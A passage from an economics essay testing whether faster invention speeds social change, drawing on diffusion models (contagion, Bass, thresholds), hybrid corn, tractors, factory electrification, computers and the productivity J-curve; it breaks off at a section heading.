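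Most of the sixteen-year delay seems to have been technical. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", because the rare situations are the difficult ones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have passed school buses with their red lights flashing, entered flooded streets and stopped working during a power cut. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over problems in construction zones, but the problems returned within months.

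Regulation played a smaller part. California allowed Waymo's freeway service before banning it, and will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Local officials, some of whom objected to the cars, have no power to regulate them. Under the state's rules, however, the whole fleet had to leave the freeways after a few cars entered construction zones, a mistake for which a human driver might get a ticket.

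The commercial cost of the ban may be large. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that it could make journeys longer and more expensive than with Uber or Lyft. But a shared car can be used far more than a private one, which Ausubel and colleagues found was on the road for only about an hour a day. If Waymo still had about 3,900 cars in November, each gave about eighteen rides a day on average. So if the technical problems are solved, driverless taxis could replace a lot of private driving long before the private cars wear out.

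### Moving people and moving information

Defenders of the argument from accelerating change can reply that transport is a poor guide to information technology because vehicles move matter. Cars, trains and aeroplanes all weigh about a ton per passenger, and air resists them as much as before. A bit of information has no fixed weight, so engineers can keep storing it in less material. Stine's list included the number of circuits in computers, which kept rising for decades after the speed of travel levelled off, although not on his schedule. Broderick, who ridiculed the speed curve, still thought a singularity might come.

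This is a good reply to anyone who uses Concorde to predict that computing will stall. It supports premise 3 less well, because many of the changes people would have to adapt to, in how they travel or where they live, involve moving matter. Information technology also needs physical equipment. Boom found customers for its turbines because data centre operators cannot get enough electricity and turbines are in short supply.

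Driverless cars are mainly an information technology, since the vehicles are ordinary and the driving software is new. Software that proves theorems can fail many times in private before it finds a proof that works, but a driverless car has to get almost every journey right among people who never agreed to take part. Better driving software therefore doesn't reach the roads until its makers and regulators trust it.

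## Why technologies spread at the speed they do

Lack of trust is only one reason why a useful technology can take decades to spread. Some people have not heard of it, and others know about it but have worked out that it would cost them more than they would gain. Some theories explain the delay by how slowly information spreads, and others by costs and benefits. The difference matters for premise 3 because news can travel faster every decade, while wages, incomes and farm sizes change at the pace of the economy.

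### Spread by contagion

The simplest theory treats a new technology like an infection. Suppose that people mix at random and learn about an invention only by meeting someone who uses it. Let P be its penetration, as a share between 0 and 1. The chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P), so

dP/dt = bP(1 − P)

The slope b combines how often people meet with how often a newly informed person adopts the technology. Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to spread the news, is fastest when half the population has the technology, and slows as fewer people are left to tell. This produces the logistic S-curve.

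The time a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent penetration can be worked out from the odds of adoption, P/(1 − P), whose natural logarithm rises by b every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 per cent and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the rise takes about 4.4/b years. With a slope b of 0.5 a year that is about 8.8 years, and with a slope of 1 it is about 4.4.

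The start is slow too. Going from 0.1 to 10 per cent penetration takes 4.7/b years, slightly longer than going from 10 to 90 per cent. If nobody has the technology, the equation keeps penetration at zero, so something outside the equation has to produce the first users.

The economic historian Paul David recounts in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003) that the economist Edwin Mansfield gave this justification for the logistic curve in 1961. Mansfield's account left out decisions to look for information and sellers' efforts to broadcast it.

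Bass (1969) added buyers who do not need to copy anyone. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the tendency to buy independently and q is the tendency to imitate. When p is zero, the equation reduces to the contagion equation. Sales peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, when F reaches ½(1 − p/q).

*Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* (Van den Bulte and Stremersch, 2003) gives typical values for household goods of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, sales peak after 2.54/0.41, or about 6.2 years, so sales of a product launched at the start of 2020 would peak around March 2026. The table shows how the peak moves if the coefficients change.

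| p | q | Years to peak sales | Share who have bought by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 46% |
| 0.06 | 0.38 | 4.2 | 42% |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 48% |
| 0.012 | 0.42 | 8.2 | 49% |

The last row uses the medians from the 293 published estimates that Van den Bulte and Stremersch collected. The average p is more than twice the median because a few products have very high values.

Bass tested the model on eleven kinds of durable consumer goods and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* recommends using the first few periods of sales to forecast the rest. But Van den Bulte and Stremersch found that the estimated ratio of q to p falls by 60 to 75 per cent when researchers have twenty years of data instead of ten. Forecasts from early sales are therefore likely to change as more data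 come in.

Contagion is the kind of diffusion that best fits premise 3. In these equations, each technology spreads at its own pace, however many others are spreading. Faster communication would also raise the slope. If hearing about a technology were all it took for people to adopt it, more inventions would mean more technologies spreading at once, and social change would accelerate after a delay.

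### Spread by thresholds

David worked out the main alternative in the 1960s while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers bought few until the mid-1850s, according to the Richmond Fed. David argued that most American farms had been too small for a reaper to pay. The traditional explanation was that the Crimean War cut off Russian grain and pushed up the price of wheat.

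A reaper cost the same however much grain its owner grew, while the labour it saved rose with the acreage. The smallest farm on which it paid was therefore

z* = yearly cost of a reaper / (labour saved per acre × wage)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reaper cost $30 a year to own and saved half a day's work per acre. At a wage of $1 a day, it would pay on farms with more than 60 acres of grain. At $1.50 a day, it would pay on farms with more than 40.

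Farms in the Midwest were getting larger, and the size at which a reaper was worth buying was falling because labour became more expensive compared with reapers. McCormick also had to improve his design, and patented the improvements in 1845. In this model, farmers who have not yet bought a reaper are right to wait and are not ignorant or slow.

David showed that this model can produce exactly the same S-curve as contagion. If farm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution, a hump with a long tail of large farms, and the threshold falls at a constant rate λ, the odds of adoption grow at the rate γλ. Here γ measures how similar the farms are in size. If γ is 2.5, a farm larger than 90 per cent of the others is about six times the size of a farm larger than only 10 per cent of them. Adoption rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the threshold falls from the larger size to the smaller. If the threshold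 falls by about 10 per cent a year, γλ is 0.25 and this rise takes about 17.6 years.

So a good logistic fit is not evidence that people copied one another. David adds that the slope in his model does not measure how profitable the invention is, since it depends only on how fast the threshold falls and how much farms differ.

The reaper fits David's explanation less well than he thought. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, examined records of early buyers and found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among them. Farmers shared reapers through local markets and cooperative arrangements, so one machine could cut grain on several farms. This undermines the idea that each farm had to be big enough to use its own machine. Cost could still have mattered, because sharing a reaper spreads its cost.

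### Hybrid corn

Economists and sociologists learned a lot about diffusion from hybrid corn. Breeders produced it by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than the varieties it replaced. Large-scale commercial use began in the early 1930s. In 1943 the rural sociologists Ryan and Gross published an influential interview study of how Iowa farmers had responded to the new seed. They described a complicated mixture of practical and personal considerations.

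In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Griliches (1957) studied the same seed. He fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and crop-reporting district, and summarized each place by its curve's origin, slope and ceiling. Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, reports that the curves fitted well in all 132 districts he used. The table below shows the main differences that Griliches (1960) set out to explain in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*.

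| | Corn Belt | Elsewhere | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (10% of corn land) | 1936 in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois | After 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia | Size of the seed market and cost of entering it |
| Slope | Steepest in and around Iowa | Shallowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta | Extra bushels per acre and acres of corn per farm |
| Ceiling | Close to 100% | 30–60% in western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas | The same two measures of profit |

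The South started late largely because it lacked suitable hybrids, and its farmers had little to do with the delay. A hybrid grows well only where the climate and growing season suit it, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Seed companies went first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn, and southern experiment stations produced few important hybrids until the mid-1940s. Much of the delay between Iowa and Alabama was therefore time breeders spent developing new hybrids. Faster invention might have shortened it, which is a point in favour of premise 3.

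Farmers in different places also switched at different speeds once good seed was on sale. The percentage gain in yield was about the same everywhere, but a 15 per cent gain adds 7.5 bushels to an acre that yields 50 and only three to an acre that yields 20. Griliches thought a larger gain sped up adoption partly because it was easier to notice. If one seed is much better than another, a farmer needs fewer trials to be sure of it.

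His results explain why some areas switched faster than others, but they explain less well why farmers in the best areas did not all switch immediately. Griliches said that farmers took time to be convinced the new corn was any good. Almost none planted hybrids on all their corn land the first time they tried them. Each trial takes a growing season, and inventing more kinds of seed would not shorten it.

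David thought Griliches had treated farmers as too similar. Hybrid corn needed more fertilizer and water to reach its full yield, so a farmer might have to buy tanks, dig a well and control more weeds. Farmers who stopped saving their own seed also needed cash for new seed after a bad harvest. Some farmers could therefore fully understand hybrid corn and still be right to refuse it.

David also pointed out that slopes depend on where researchers draw boundaries. A single curve for the whole country would start in Iowa in the 1930s and finish in the South much later, so its slope would be lower than those of many states. If slope measured profitability, hybrid corn would appear less profitable for American farmers as a whole than for farmers in most of the places that grew it.

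### Griliches and the rural sociologists

In 1957 Griliches wrote that, in the long run and across different areas, sociological variables "tend to cancel themselves out" and leave economic ones as the main determinants of technological change. Rural sociologists objected that farmers adopt a method more readily when it fits what they already do and believe, and that much depends on whom they talk to and trust.

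Griliches answered that this was a "false dichotomy", because an innovation that fits badly with a farm's existing methods is less profitable there, and a farmer who has heard little about it will underestimate the profit. David calls this something of a retreat from what Griliches had written in 1957. But it also let Griliches count almost anything as part of profitability, and both sides thought they had won the argument.

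In his 1960 article, Griliches was more careful. He accepted that personality, education and social position could determine which farmer in a district adopted first, and argued only that they varied too little between areas to explain why whole regions differed. He tried and failed to explain the differences between states with measures of living standards. He also admitted that poor people and poor corn land usually went together, which made their effects hard to separate. The western edge of the Corn Belt was a useful exception, because farmers there were not especially poor but their yields were low and unreliable, and they were slow to adopt hybrids.

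I think Griliches was right about regions but did not refute the sociologists, who were mostly studying individuals. His broader idea of profit is also hard to test. He predicted that whenever farmers seemed to ignore a profitable change, closer study would show it was less profitable than it looked, and someone who holds that view can always look for another hidden cost.

Late in life, he said in an interview published in 2000 that much of the economy is far behind the best available knowledge. Some of the gap exists because new methods would not be profitable at current costs, and some because they are still spreading.

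### Factories, tractors and locomotives

Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways, nearly all of which required firms to buy heavy equipment. It took an average of 7.8 years for half of the large firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, with a range of less than one year to fifteen. He found that most of the variation in how quickly the innovations spread was explained by how profitable each one was and how much it cost relative to a firm's assets.

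He measured profitability as the time firms normally expected an investment to take to pay for itself, divided by the time the innovation took. An innovation that paid for itself twice as fast as firms expected would have a ratio of 2. In three of the four industries, leaving out the effect of the innovation's price, the slope would then be about 0.5, and the innovation would take almost nine years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of firms. With a ratio of 3, it would take a little over four years.

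Mansfield's equation fits his data almost perfectly, but he estimated six numbers from twelve cases, so a close fit is not very surprising. Stokey notes that the results are also somewhat sensitive to one unusual case, tin cans. Mansfield tested whether later innovations spread faster and found no statistically significant trend, though with only twelve cases he could easily have missed one.

Tractors show more clearly that adoption can depend on something other than the machine. They went on sale in the United States in 1910, and the price of a tractor of a given quality fell most sharply before 1920, yet farmers bought very few in those years and were still replacing horses in the 1950s. Manuelli and Seshadri, whose 2014 study Stokey describes, explain the delay by farm wages, which were roughly flat until the mid-1930s and then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War. Rising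 wages made horse teams more expensive to keep because they needed more labour than tractors. Their model reproduces the whole transition well without assuming that farmers were slow to learn about tractors.

Farms also changed to suit the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that adopting tractors made farms larger. For a long time, many farmers kept both horses and tractors, mostly because early tractors could not do every job. So both farm size and tractor quality changed as tractors spread.

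Diesel locomotives spread in a similar way, but the reasons are less well understood. American railways first used one in 1925. Diesels were more efficient than steam engines from the start, yet they made up only about 10 per cent of locomotives in 1945, before rising to almost 90 per cent by 1955. Stokey suggests that the Depression and the war discouraged investment in diesels and that rising wages later encouraged it, but says that checking this would require more data on costs.

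### Telling imitation from income

Imitation and thresholds can produce the same curve, so Van den Bulte and Stremersch compared curves for 52 consumer products in 28 countries, though 72 per cent of their estimates came from the United States. The higher the ratio of q to p, the more pronounced a product's S-curve. If people copy each other, the ratio should be higher in cultures where they conform more or care more about status. If they buy when their incomes allow it, the ratio should depend on how unequal incomes are.

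They found evidence for both. The ratio was higher in less individualistic countries, more status-conscious countries and countries with more unequal incomes. They had predicted that people in cultures that dislike uncertainty would rely more on imitation, but these people seemed to rely on it less. Products with competing standards had especially pronounced S-curves, and for those products the effects of culture largely disappeared.

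The link with inequality is weaker evidence for thresholds than it looks. The simulation used to illustrate the prediction compared two populations facing a price that falls by about 10 per cent a year. The more unequal population produced a ratio of 20, and the other a ratio of 6. But people in the more unequal population were willing to pay only half as much on average. If the averages were equal, the more unequal population would have more rich people buying early and more poor people buying late, so its S-curve would be less pronounced. The theory therefore does not clearly predict the observed link.

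Imitation and individual gain can also work together. Gonçalves, Laguna and Iglesias (2012), in *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted*, modelled people who adopt when

A − u + Jn > 0

Here A is the appeal of the product, u is a person's resistance to it, n is the share of people who have already adopted, and J is the strength of social influence. Values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With A at 0.01, 1 per cent of people adopt without encouragement from others. If J is 0.5, adoption stops at 2 per cent. If J is 0.9, it stops at 10 per cent, and if J is 1, everyone eventually adopts.

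The model shows how products with the same appeal can end up with very different numbers of users. It does not reproduce the logistic curve, because adoption grows at a roughly steady rate when J is 1 and slows from the beginning when J is lower. The real world may have more people with resistance near the middle, which would help produce an S-shape.

### Five attributes, and who decides

The sociologist Everett Rogers summarized decades of diffusion research in five attributes that make people adopt an innovation quickly. Neumann writes on Reaction Wheel that the most important is usually relative advantage, or how much better the innovation is than what people already have. Refrigerators spread faster than separate freezers mainly because they were more useful to most people. The other attributes are how well the innovation fits people's habits and needs, how simple it is, how easily people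 can try it, and how easily they can see others benefit from it.

Hybrid corn scored well on ease of trial, since a farmer could buy a little seed and plant one small plot. A reaper was harder to try because a farmer had to buy a whole one, at least until neighbours started sharing them. Neumann thinks ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, scored highly on all five attributes. It was free, people used it by typing into a box, which they were already used to doing, and the news was full of people trying it.

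Most of these attributes can also be described as costs or benefits. A complex product takes longer to learn, and an incompatible one forces its owner to change other things. Trials and visible results make it easier to find out whether a product is worth having. So Rogers's list fits Griliches's later view fairly well, although Rogers dismissed Griliches's original claim about sociological variables as ridiculous.

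Rogers reported that the five attributes explain 49 to 87 per cent of the variation in the speed of adoption. Neumann looked for independent support for this figure and found only academics citing Rogers, who had cited the previous edition of his own book. It is safer to treat the list as a guide to what might matter.

The speed of adoption also depends on who decides. Adoption is usually fastest when an authority can require it, as a government does with seat belts or an employer with office software. It is slower when individuals choose for themselves, and slowest when a group has to agree. An authority can also stop a technology just as quickly, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for technologies that a few people can impose on many others than for those that need widespread agreement.

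### A strong and a weak form of the objection

The objection that diffusion is economic rather than purely technical has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, incomes, wages, habits and institutions determine how fast a technology spreads, whatever its quality, so faster technical progress would do almost nothing to speed up adoption. In the weak form, people adopt a technology when they expect to gain more than it costs them. Better technology raises that gain and so speeds up adoption, but it is only one influence among several.

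The strong form of the objection is hard to defend. Griliches found that farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where it raised their yields more, and he later named its growing yield advantage over ordinary corn and its falling price as the main reasons it spread. McCormick also had to improve his reaper before it became popular.

In *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, Woo and Magee (2017) studied 18 products in the United States, from cars and washing machines to laptops and hospital scanners. They matched each product to its main technology and measured how fast that technology improved each year. Products with faster-improving technologies spread faster. The relationship was strongest up to 10 per cent penetration, weaker between 10 and 30 per cent, and no longer statistically significant between 30 and 50 per cent.

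One study found that microprocessors improved by about 36 per cent a year on the measure it used, and electric motors by about 3 per cent. Allowing for price and type of buyer, it estimated that a product that relied on microprocessors would reach its first 10 per cent of users about twice as fast as one that relied on motors. A twelvefold difference in the rate of improvement came with only about a twofold difference in the speed of early adoption.

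That estimate is rough. Five of the 18 products, including the dishwasher and the clothes dryer, share a single figure for electric motors, which seems a poor measure of how much dishwashers improved. Most of the fast-improving products are recent, so some of the effect may come from higher incomes. The paper reports that improvement did not slow when adoption did, but the later periods it compared included the earlier ones, which would tend to hide a slowdown. The fitted relationship is exponential, so it would favour premise 3 at much higher rates of improvement, but no technology in the sample improved by more than 48 per cent a year.

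Rapid improvement can also make people wait to buy. In a model that David developed with Olsen in the 1980s, a firm buys a machine when a year's gain from using it exceeds a year's interest on its price plus the expected fall in its price that year. If a machine costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the price is stable, the firm should buy once the machine would bring in more than $50 a year. If the price is falling by 20 per cent a year, that threshold rises to $250. Woo and Magee set this effect aside because their method could not isolate it.

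The weak form is enough to challenge premise 3 if gains from better technology often depend on things that change slowly. Farmers did not rush to buy tractors when tractors became cheaper, but bought many more after wages rose. A defender of the premise can reply that a large enough gain would outweigh almost any cost. Griliches and Mansfield partly support this reply, since they found that people adopted more profitable innovations faster. But neither studied gains far larger than those that farmers and factories had already seen.

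These models also treat one technology at a time, so they cannot show how long a queue of inventions would become. American farmers were adopting hybrid seed, fertilizer and tractors in the same decades, and had to pay for them all from the same savings and credit. But a farmer who harvested more corn had more money for a tractor, so adopting one invention could also speed up adoption of the next.

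## From first use to full use

Farmers who bought tractors but kept their horses counted as tractor owners, although the horses may still have done most of the work. People who think inventions change society quickly usually cite penetration, which can rise within a few years. Those who raise the diffusion objection usually cite depth of use, or the time firms need to reorganise around a new method, which can be decades. Factories, for example, had electric motors for about forty years before they got most of the benefit.

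### Electric motors in factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Thomas Edison had opened a large power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 only about 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

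In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped work in a whole room. Belts ran between floors through holes that also let fires spread.

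Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Most replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the rest of the system. At a textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. During the 1890s some factories switched to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines, so that an idle department could shut down. Under "unit drive", every machine had its own motor and the shafts were eliminated. This became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s.

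Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up at most about 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so this saved less than 1 per cent of total costs. The big gains came from using the building differently. With unit drive, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901 a professor who had collected manufacturers' reports said that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He advocated electric power, and firms with good results were probably more likely to report them.

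David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the walls of new factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms put up lighter, single-storey buildings in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next.

The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The two productivity columns are set so that 1879 equals 100.

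| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent in the following decade. David and Wright found that 13 of the 14 main industry groups improved faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, which suggests a common cause.

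Some of this delay follows from arithmetic. If electrification makes a factory 30 per cent more productive and P is the share of workers in electrified factories, average productivity is 1 + 0.3P times its old level. When P is 5 per cent, the whole industry gains only 1.5 per cent, which is easy to miss. The average rises fastest when P does, which on an S-curve is at about 50 per cent. If the 30 per cent gain is itself growing because factories are still learning, the fastest improvement comes later.

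Evidence from individual factories is newer. The national census records that would have provided it no longer exist, so *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), by the economist Will Damron, uses reports that North Carolina published between 1905 and 1926. Manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those who did not. The national figures were therefore slow to rise partly because few firms had electrified.

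### Why the redesign took so long

Owners of old factories often had good reason to keep them. In an invented example, an old factory costs $90 to run for each batch of goods, and a modern one costs $70 to run plus $30 to build. The owner of the old factory has already paid for the building, so he compares $90 with $100 and keeps the old factory. A newcomer has to build either way. If the old design also costs $30 to build, the newcomer compares $120 with $100 and chooses the modern one.

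Real firms behaved in much this way. According to Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the early adopters were mainly new industries building their first plants, such as makers of electrical machinery and transport equipment. Older industries waited for their buildings to wear out. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that used an electric motor to drive its old shafts until 1962.

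The machines had to change too. In 1901 toolmakers still designed most of their products for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 per cent of their range to take individual motors, but a textbook from 1928 still described the built-in motor as a trend.

Factories also needed a supply of electricity. In 1909 they generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57 per cent of it from utilities. Engineers had to develop steam turbines and long-distance transmission before factories could make this change. David and Wright add that the utilities had to escape regulation by individual towns before they could build regional networks.

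Even when the equipment was available, firms had to learn how to use it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them free of charge, because a badly used motor brought little benefit. Experts also disagreed about the best arrangement. As late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric wrote that it was hard to choose between group drive and unit drive without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions.

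Economists call this spending on buildings, equipment, skills and reorganisation complementary investment, because the new technology is profitable only once firms have made it. Faster invention would have shortened some of the delay. If better turbines and machine tools had been invented ten years earlier, factories would probably have electrified sooner. But faster invention would not have made sound buildings wear out sooner, although a much larger gain from electrifying could have persuaded their owners to abandon them.

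Electricity was one of several causes of the surge in the 1920s. David and Wright also credit the end of mass immigration from Europe. After 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker. High investment in new plants also helped. If wages and investment had stayed low, American manufacturers might have taken longer to redesign their factories.

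### Electricity and computers compared

Electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, meaning they have many uses across the economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared how the two spread in the United States. They dated the start of each era to the year when the technology reached 1 per cent in the median industry, measured as a share of mechanical power for electricity and of the capital stock for information technology.

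| | Electricity | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the era | 1894 | 1971 |
| Landmark that year | Niagara Falls power station | Intel's first microprocessor |
| End of rapid adoption | about 1929 | not yet reached in 2003 |
| Fall in price | about 10-fold, 1903–2000 | about 10,000-fold, 1960–1999 |
| Spread across industries | fairly uniform | very uneven |

These figures imply that the price of electricity halved about every 29 years, and the price of computing about every three. Yet information technology spread through industry more slowly than electricity had, and households bought personal computers about as fast as they had connected to electricity. Nearly 70 per cent of homes had electric service in 1929, 35 years after the electricity era began. If adoption followed technical progress alone, computers should have spread far faster than electricity.

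The comparison has weaknesses. The price of computing fell mainly because each new machine could do more, so the price of a computer fell much less. Horsepower and the value of equipment are very different measures. The result also depends on the start dates, as it did with the telephone and the television. Firms were using large computers in the 1950s, and starting then would make computing look even slower. Dating electricity from Edison's power station would add twelve years to its era.

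David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, found a closer match. The share of factory power that came from motors driving machines on the factory floor grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, and the share of equipment services that came from computers grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. But his computer data stopped in 1992, and he extrapolated the last five years. The rate up to 1992 was about 31 per cent, so the match is partly a product of the extrapolation. David warned that such resemblances are more likely than not to be coincidences.

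His account of how offices used computers is better evidence. In the 1980s many firms bought personal computers but kept their mainframes, and used the new machines largely as terminals for the old ones. Like factories with group drive, they paid for two systems and did little reorganising.

Both eras began with slow productivity growth, and Jovanovic and Rousseau expected growth in the first half of this century to be higher than in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth in the first two decades was lower. American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s but slowed again after about 2004, whereas the surge of the 1920s began a period of rapid growth that lasted into the 1970s.

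### Arrival and depth across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use there. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the lag from how use grew over time. Starting later shifts a country's usage curve to the right without changing its shape, and using the technology less shifts the curve down. Because growth slows as a technology ages, the bend in the curve shows how long ago a country started, even when its total use is low.

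The average lag was 45 years, but it was much shorter for newer technologies. Steamships and motor ships took more than a century to reach the average country, while personal computers took around fifteen years. Technologies reached rich countries much sooner than poor ones. Comin and Hobijn estimated that these differences in timing explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

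In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri separated when 25 technologies arrived in a country from how intensively the country used them. The gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries has narrowed, but the gap in intensity of use has widened. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the growing inequality between countries in the nineteenth century to late arrival, and in the twentieth century to less intensive use.

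Shorter lags are good evidence for premise 3, because inventions now reach most of the world soon after someone makes them. The shorter lags also show that news and trade no longer delay technologies as they once did. Defenders can add that a singularity need not begin everywhere at once.

Depth of use supports the objection. A country can install its first telephone exchange early and still have very few telephones fifty years later if most people cannot afford one. But the widening gap between countries may only mean that use deepened more slowly in poor countries than in rich ones, so it does not show that use deepens slowly in rich countries. The electric motor is better evidence of that, since it took decades to reach full use in one of the richest countries in the world.

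### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can also make a useful technology look like a failure. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that national accounts record the purchase of a computer but miss most of the investment in reorganising a firm around it. The accounts include the hours spent reorganising but don't count the improved organisation as output.

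A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For three years, ten of them stop making units and redesign the business. Recorded output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although everyone is working as hard as before. When the ten return to production under the new design, output rises from 90 to 115 units a year, and measured productivity rises by 28 per cent.

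Neither figure is right, because the firm spent 30 years of labour on an asset that the accounts leave out. If a normal return on that asset is 10 per cent, three of the extra 15 units are that return, and the true gain in productivity is 12 per cent. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises too much, in a J-shaped curve.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate American firms' hidden investment. They concluded that, after allowing for the investment that went with computer hardware and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed. But share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' moods, so this large correction depends heavily on how well the method separates these from the value of a firm's organisation.

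Defenders of premise 3 can use the J-curve to argue that weak productivity figures do not prove that little is changing, because firms may be reorganising intensively during the dip. Their opponents can use it too, since it implies that the gains depend on slow and expensive reorganisation. The theory is also hard to refute early on, because measured productivity falls at first whether the technology is useful or firms have wasted their money on it, and only later figures show which is the case. David stressed that the recovery is never guaranteed, since firms may invest in approaches that lead nowhere.

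### How far the cases generalise

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and there may not be many more. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, cite a survey of eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies, in which only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on every list. They doubt that steam qualifies, because after more than 150 years of use, two-thirds of steam power was still in coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture. David and Wright thought the longer lists were becoming too long, since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

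Ristuccia and Solomou also tested whether electricity raised manufacturing productivity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War, and found no general boost. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the link between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best.

This is evidence against any rule that a general-purpose technology must produce a surge. But in the paper's data, the other four countries used about as much electricity per worker in the mid-1930s as American factories had used in 1920, when the American surge was just beginning. British firms also paid about 50 per cent more for power than American ones. If the gains depend on intensive use, the period tested may have ended before they appeared.

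Technologies also differ in what they offer. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* notes that steam provided power and the internet made communication easier, but economists have concentrated on what these technologies have in common, especially the cost to each firm of adapting them. Two or three cases therefore can't establish a law that full use takes forty years. But they show specific causes of delay, such as buildings that are still usable and machines designed for the old method, and we can check whether a new technology faces the same ones.

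Shorter adoption lags might suggest that the limits are loosening. Comin and Hobijn estimated that a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag about 4.3 years shorter. Inventions made ten years apart would then arrive 5.7 years apart, so a country would receive new technologies about 1.75 times as fast as people invented them. This supports premise 3, but the effect is temporary. At that rate, a lag of 45 years would shrink to nothing in about a century, and after that technologies could arrive no faster than people invent them. As with the charts of household products, the sample is probably missing recent technologies that are spreading slowly.

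American factories were using electricity to drive machines within a year of Edison's first sales of power, so eliminating that delay would have brought the productivity surge forward by only about a year. The better test of acceleration is whether the time between first use and full use is shrinking. Electricity took about 35 years to go from 1 per cent use in the median industry to a plateau, and use of information technology was still rising after 32 years. On this evidence, this stage has not sped up, although computing improved much faster than electricity did.

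## What slow sectors do to economy-wide growth

The economist Charles Jones points out that a desk today holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Workers have not become 100 million times more productive. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), average American income has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, throughout the arrival of electrification, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Economists therefore ask whether very fast progress in one part of the economy can make the whole economy accelerate without limit. Slow adoption is only part of the problem, because even if everybody adopted a new technology on the day it came out, the work it could not do would still limit output.

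### If a fifth of all work took no time

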